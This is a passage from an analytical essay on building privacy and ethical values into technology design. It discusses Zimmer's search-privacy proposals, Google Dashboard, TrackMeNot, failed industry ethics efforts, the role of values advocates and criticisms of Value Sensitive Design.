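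On the first part, Zimmer does better than most of the writers Rieder criticizes, because he has a theory of what privacy is and uses the spheres of mobility to give a reason to care about it. But he mostly bases that reason on the aspirations of American culture, which may not persuade someone who doesn't share them. Rieder draws on the political philosophers John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas to argue for plurality, autonomy and access as the principles for search. His foundation is more explicit, but it mainly concerns which opinions get heard and barely covers records.

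The charge of vagueness fits *Privacy on Planet Google* quite well. Zimmer ends the article hoping that his analysis will help future efforts to design laws, policies and technologies, but doesn't say what these should be. Elsewhere he does consider specific changes to Google, as well as TrackMeNot, a tool that hides a person's searches among automatically generated ones.

Rieder's own example shows how specific a remedy can be, and also how values can conflict. Wikia Search was an open search engine led by Jimmy Wales, the co-founder of Wikipedia. Its members leaned towards storing as little user data as possible and identifying only users who chose to be identified. But they also wanted a community of users to rank the results and govern the project openly, which is difficult if nobody knows who is voting.

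*Did You Find It on the Internet?*, an essay from about 2021, illustrates the same difficulty with image searches for "professor". Women made up 42 percent of tenured and tenure-track faculty in the United States but about 20 to 22 percent of the people in the results. A designer who put accuracy first might aim for 42 percent, and one who put equality first might aim for half. A third who ranked the images by clicks would respect users' choices in a sense, but would probably reinforce the existing stereotype. Each could claim to be acting on a widely shared value.

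Zimmer's argument about search leaves a similar choice open. A search company could delete its logs after an hour, a month or a year, and it could keep email records separate from search records or combine them. Deleting logs sooner or keeping the records separate better protects the user's freedom to explore, but may make some results less relevant. The spheres of mobility give designers a reason to accept some loss of relevance, but don't help them work out how much to accept.

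## Putting values into designs outside the university

A search company needs a reason to delete its logs after a month rather than a year. Zimmer doubted that lawmakers would soon agree on a workable law for search engines, and he thought the companies gained too much from personal data to restrain themselves through voluntary codes. He therefore looked to the design of the search engine, where he hoped privacy would be a criterion from the start.

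### Zimmer's proposals for Google

In his 2007 dissertation, Zimmer proposed that Google choose defaults that don't enrol people in data collection, limit the links between its services, and build a centre where users could see, correct and delete their data. Under the first two proposals, opening a Gmail account would no longer link someone's name to their searches unless they asked for it.

Only Google could carry out these proposals, and it had the same commercial reasons to refuse them as to refuse a voluntary code. Relying on design therefore has the same weakness as self-regulation. When Google launched a tool resembling the third proposal, the trade publication InternetNews treated it as self-regulation in *Google, Ad Networks Tighten Privacy Controls*.

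The tool was Google Dashboard, which appeared in November 2009. Whitten, Adan and Mayer (2009) announced it on Google's blog as a summary of the data in more than 20 products, with links to the settings for each. Zimmer (2009) wrote in *Google Dashboard* that the launch had excited him. However, he judged the tool convenient but short on transparency, choice and control. He had asked for a place where people could see everything Google gathered through "dataveillance", Roger Clarke's word for monitoring people through the systematic use of data about them.

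Dashboard covered only what people did while signed in. John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog objected that it ignored the data Google tied to cookies and computer addresses. Dashboard also added no new controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google’s ‘Dashboard’ allows users some insight into which data the company stores* (2009), and didn't tell users how long Google kept their data.

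Including the signed-out data could have let one family member read another's searches, if Google showed a cookie's search history to whoever was using that browser. Privacy Patterns, a catalogue of design solutions, describes this risk. It also warns that designers who want a complete dashboard may link an account to data that would otherwise have stayed separate. Zimmer's second and third proposals therefore conflict, because Google has to link more of a person's data to show it more completely in the centre.

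Google later added controls beyond access to data. A redesigned account page let people opt out of some kinds of collection, including search and location history, according to the Benton Institute's *How Google’s new central privacy page works*. Google's *Putting you in control* (2019) describes tools that delete records automatically and an incognito mode in more of its apps, including Maps. Automatic deletion limits only how long Google keeps data, not what it collects. Where a setting starts switched on, people are enrolled until they opt out, the reverse of the default Zimmer wanted.

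Google has since linked more of its services, for example through Personal Intelligence, the opt-in feature described earlier.

### TrackMeNot and other university projects

Some designs don't need the company's agreement. TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum released in 2006, sends made-up queries to search engines in the background. If someone makes 10 searches while the extension sends 90, a query picked at random from the log has a one in ten chance of being real. The company still collects every query, but it can no longer be sure what the person wanted to know.

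Decoys work only if they look like real searches. Decoys would rarely include the place and family names that gave away the AOL user, so the reporters could probably still have found her, though they would have been less certain which of the other searches were hers.

Manders-Huits and Zimmer count TrackMeNot among the successes of value-conscious design. They also list the cookie tools described earlier, browser tools that Jean Camp and colleagues made to protect people from fraud and identity theft, and RAPUNSEL, a computer game that teaches programming to middle-school girls. All of these came from academic teams that already agreed the values mattered. Howe and Nissenbaum built TrackMeNot on Mozilla's open-source browser framework and posted it on a website, so they had little reason to think about production costs, advertising or profit.

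### Two attempts in industry

Encouraged by these projects, Zimmer approached the developers of vehicle safety communication. He had support from PORTIA, a research project funded by the US National Science Foundation. He spoke with managers and engineers, read their technical white papers and circulated his findings about surveillance. Some designers thought encryption already protected drivers, and others dismissed the threat.

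Other designers were more sympathetic, but Zimmer couldn't work with them for long because of staff changes and legal concerns. Working groups also cancelled privacy workshops. He and Manders-Huits report that his efforts still raised some awareness of the problem.

Manders-Huits had a much better starting position, as part of a team of academics specialising in the ethics of information technology whom a Dutch project had invited to take part. The project was developing a user profiling infrastructure, a system for building profiles of people and sharing them between organisations. For example, an online bookshop could pass a customer's profile to a film rental company, which would use it to predict what the customer wanted to watch. The police might also use such a system to monitor purchases across many websites.

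The ethicists took part in design meetings, studied the relevant literature and identified points where the project could protect privacy. But they found it hard to turn values into requirements the engineers could implement, partly because the system was still being developed. Then new managers arrived who didn't share the earlier commitment to ethics. When they needed to get the project back on schedule, dropping the ethical work seemed the easiest way to do it.

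The two efforts failed at different points. Zimmer never became part of the design team. Manders-Huits and her colleagues did, but a change of management undid their work. An invitation gives ethicists access to a design team but doesn't protect them after they join.

Manders-Huits and Zimmer attribute the difference between their failures and the earlier successes mainly to the setting. That is plausible, but their evidence is two first-hand accounts, and the projects differed in other ways. A small team can finish a browser extension by itself, while seven carmakers and a government department had to cooperate on vehicle communication. We also can't tell from the list of successes how many university projects failed. Some companies were evidently open to this kind of work. Manders-Huits, who published her dissertation as Huits (2010), *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology*,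 mentions Value Sensitive Design projects for Microsoft and Intel, though not how they turned out.

### Whose values, and which ones win

Manders-Huits and Zimmer identified three challenges from their experience. A project team has to justify its framework of values, define the role of a values advocate, and deal with competing values. A values advocate is a member of the design team who identifies and argues for ethical values.

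To justify a framework, the team first has to decide whose values count. These might be the engineers' values alone, or also those of managers, contractors and customers. The team can let a moral position emerge during the work or start from one it has already chosen. Either way, Manders-Huits and Zimmer want the team to state its position explicitly, so that others know what to expect from the technology.

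Designers can leave some choices to users. The designers of RAPUNSEL let players adjust their characters when none of the ready-made categories of gender, race and so on suited them. Manders-Huits and Zimmer doubt that a commercial game would offer as much flexibility, because economic interests might limit the number of options.

In a later version of the paper, a chapter of Manders-Huits's dissertation, they apply the same idea to search. A typical search page has a text box and a button, but no way to say whether the company should log the query. Some people might give up personalised results to protect their privacy, and others might not, but the design decides for all of them. Asking before every search would cause the same kind of distraction that the cookie project found, so a setting that people choose once and can easily change seems better.

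Competing values are harder to handle, because a company also wants efficiency and profit. Manders-Huits and Zimmer hold that designers should sometimes build in an ethical value even when it conflicts with these goals or with majority opinion. For search, they describe an argument from duty, that Google should live up to its motto "Don't be evil", and an argument from consequences, that users gain more from personalised results than they lose in privacy.

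They then set out to confirm the first argument and confront the second, so they start from their conclusion. They rightly point out that the benefits of personalisation don't automatically outweigh the harms, but this doesn't show that the harms outweigh the benefits. To persuade an engineer who accepts the second argument, they would need to explain why the harms are greater in this case, and for which users.

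### What authority a values advocate would need

Manders-Huits and Zimmer compare three roles for the advocate:

- In the authoritarian role, the advocate decides the ethical questions and imposes the decisions from above, often through confrontation.
- In the supporting role, the advocate points out when the team is making an ethical choice and what the alternatives are, without recommending any of them.
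- In the leadership role, the advocate teaches the rest of the team about the values at stake and presses strongly for some choices, while everyone shares responsibility for the result.

They prefer the leadership role because they think the authoritarian role may be too heavy-handed and the supporting role too passive. In the later version, they rename the leadership role the collaborative role and make the advocate an equal member of the team who can assert authority over value choices when necessary.

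Their examples of the other two roles come from campaigning on search privacy. In 2007 Privacy International published a report that strongly criticised the large internet companies, and industry experts dismissed it as biased and poorly researched. The Center for Democracy and Technology published a milder report, which critics dismissed because some of the search companies in it helped fund the group. These cases suggest that an advocate needs both good relations with the industry and some independence from it. But both groups worked from outside the companies, so the cases are weak evidence about how an advocate would fare on a design team.

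The Dutch project is a better test. Its ethicists attended the meetings and advised on the design, but they couldn't stop a manager from dropping their work to save time. Equal standing with the engineers wouldn't have helped, since the manager could overrule them too.

To survive in that project, an advocate would have needed some power that the manager couldn't remove, such as a protected budget, access to someone more senior, or a right to delay a release until the team had dealt with a serious problem. Any of these would move the advocate towards the authoritarian role. A reasonable compromise is for the advocate to rely on persuasion for most decisions and have a veto over a few that everyone agrees on at the start.

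Even a values advocate's veto lasts only as long as senior management allows it. An outside requirement, such as a condition of funding or a law, would be harder to drop. Zimmer turned to design because he doubted that the law would solve the problem, but an advocate may need legal backing to have much effect.

An advocate also has to understand the technology. Manders-Huits and Zimmer note that this is especially hard with search, because companies reveal little about how their systems work. They mention that training engineers in ethics might remove the need for an outside advocate, but don't develop the idea. Such engineers might well be better than an outsider at turning values into requirements, but a manager could still overrule them.

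### Whether the method needs an ethical theory

Manders-Huits also came to doubt Value Sensitive Design, the best-known method for this work. In *What Values in Design?*, a 2011 article that is also a chapter of her dissertation, she argued that the method lacks an ethical theory. Its practitioners find out what people value, but in her view it gives them no way to decide what people ought to value, or which value should take priority when two conflict.

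She gives the example of an online system that advises patients with aneurysms on their treatment. The patients don't know how the system reaches its advice or what other treatments exist. Suppose many of them tell researchers that they fear for their autonomy. The designers don't know whether the patients have understood the system, or whether they all mean the same thing by autonomy. Even if the designers knew this, it wouldn't be clear how much weight to give autonomy against, say, privacy or trust.

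She also argues that designers who use the method infer what ought to be from what is. Tracking a website's users could be wrong even if most of them don't mind it. Batya Friedman and her colleagues explicitly accept that facts alone don't establish values. Manders-Huits replies that designers using their method still derive values from facts in practice, when they take the views of the people affected as their moral guide.

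Her criticism seems too harsh on the cookie project, which took its criteria for consent partly from research ethics and didn't simply ask users what they wanted. It applies better to UrbanSim, which simulates land use and transport. The people involved had widely different values, and the designers let them choose the indicators relevant to those values. This approach respects disagreement, but doesn't separate moral values from mere preferences or settle what a city should build.

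Manders-Huits wants each project to state its ethical theory and use it to justify its decisions. She doesn't say which theory designers should choose, but the choice can affect the decision. In her work with Zimmer on search, an argument from duty favoured privacy, while one from consequences could favour personalisation. Naming a theory would make a team's reasoning easier to check, but the team could pick whichever theory gave the answer it wanted.

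Some later writers have accepted the criticism and proposed a theory, and Donia and Shaw (2021) describe several of these replies in *Ethics and Values in Design*. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren recommend mid-level theories, such as Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles for medical ethics. In *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, Jacobs uses Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, which are things every person should be able to do or be. In *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, Cenci and Cawthorne prefer Amartya Sen's version of the capability approach because it relies on open deliberation, which leaves more room for disagreement about values.

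Nussbaum's list would give designers a reason to reject a popular feature that deprived some people of a central capability. It is less useful when every option leaves people with all ten capabilities to some degree. For example, it probably couldn't settle whether a search company should keep its logs for a month or a year.

Others think a theory would hinder this work. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins want ethicists in laboratories to point out the morally relevant features of a project, so that the designers have to make explicit decisions about trade-offs. Philip Brey warns that an analysis based on one theory depends on readers accepting that theory. Not relying on one theory is an advantage for someone joining a team of engineers with different moral views. But an explicit decision can still be a bad one. The Dutch managers could have openly decided that the schedule mattered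 more than privacy, and this approach gives no grounds for telling them they were wrong.

### How much power designers have

A better theory would help only if designers could act on it. Donia and Shaw examined 18 approaches to ethics in design and rated how much freedom each assumes designers have. They rated 12 as high, 6 as moderate and none as low. They also reviewed 13 critiques and rated only one as low, a paper in which Feng and Feenberg argue that culture and history shape a product more than its immediate designers do.

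Donia and Shaw put the 2009 paper by Manders-Huits and Zimmer in the high group. The rating fits the paper's remedy, an advocate who deliberately builds values into a design even when they conflict with its other objectives. It fits the paper's two projects much less well, because people outside the ethicists' control determined what happened in both. The ratings measure how much power writers assume designers have, not how much they actually have.

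For *Values by Design Imaginaries*, Wong (2020) interviewed user experience professionals at large technology companies. These professionals design interfaces and research how people use products. He also observed meetups on technology and values in the San Francisco Bay Area. The professionals he interviewed already considered values part of their work. They raised ethical concerns while designing interfaces and also tried to change how their companies made decisions.

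Much of this was what Wong calls soft resistance. The professionals tried to shift existing practices towards ethical ends while appearing to do their ordinary jobs. They might express a concern as a metric, or present user research in a way that made colleagues notice a problem. This approach doesn't need a values advocate with formal authority, and a manager may find it harder to cut than a separate ethics programme. But people who have to keep up that appearance can't oppose a project very openly.

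Because Wong chose people who were already committed to this work, his interviews don't show how common it is. They do suggest that the Dutch ethicists could have tried to get privacy into the ordinary technical requirements early on. If they had succeeded, the new managers would have had to remove it from the system instead of just ending the ethical work. But the ethicists had found writing such requirements especially difficult.
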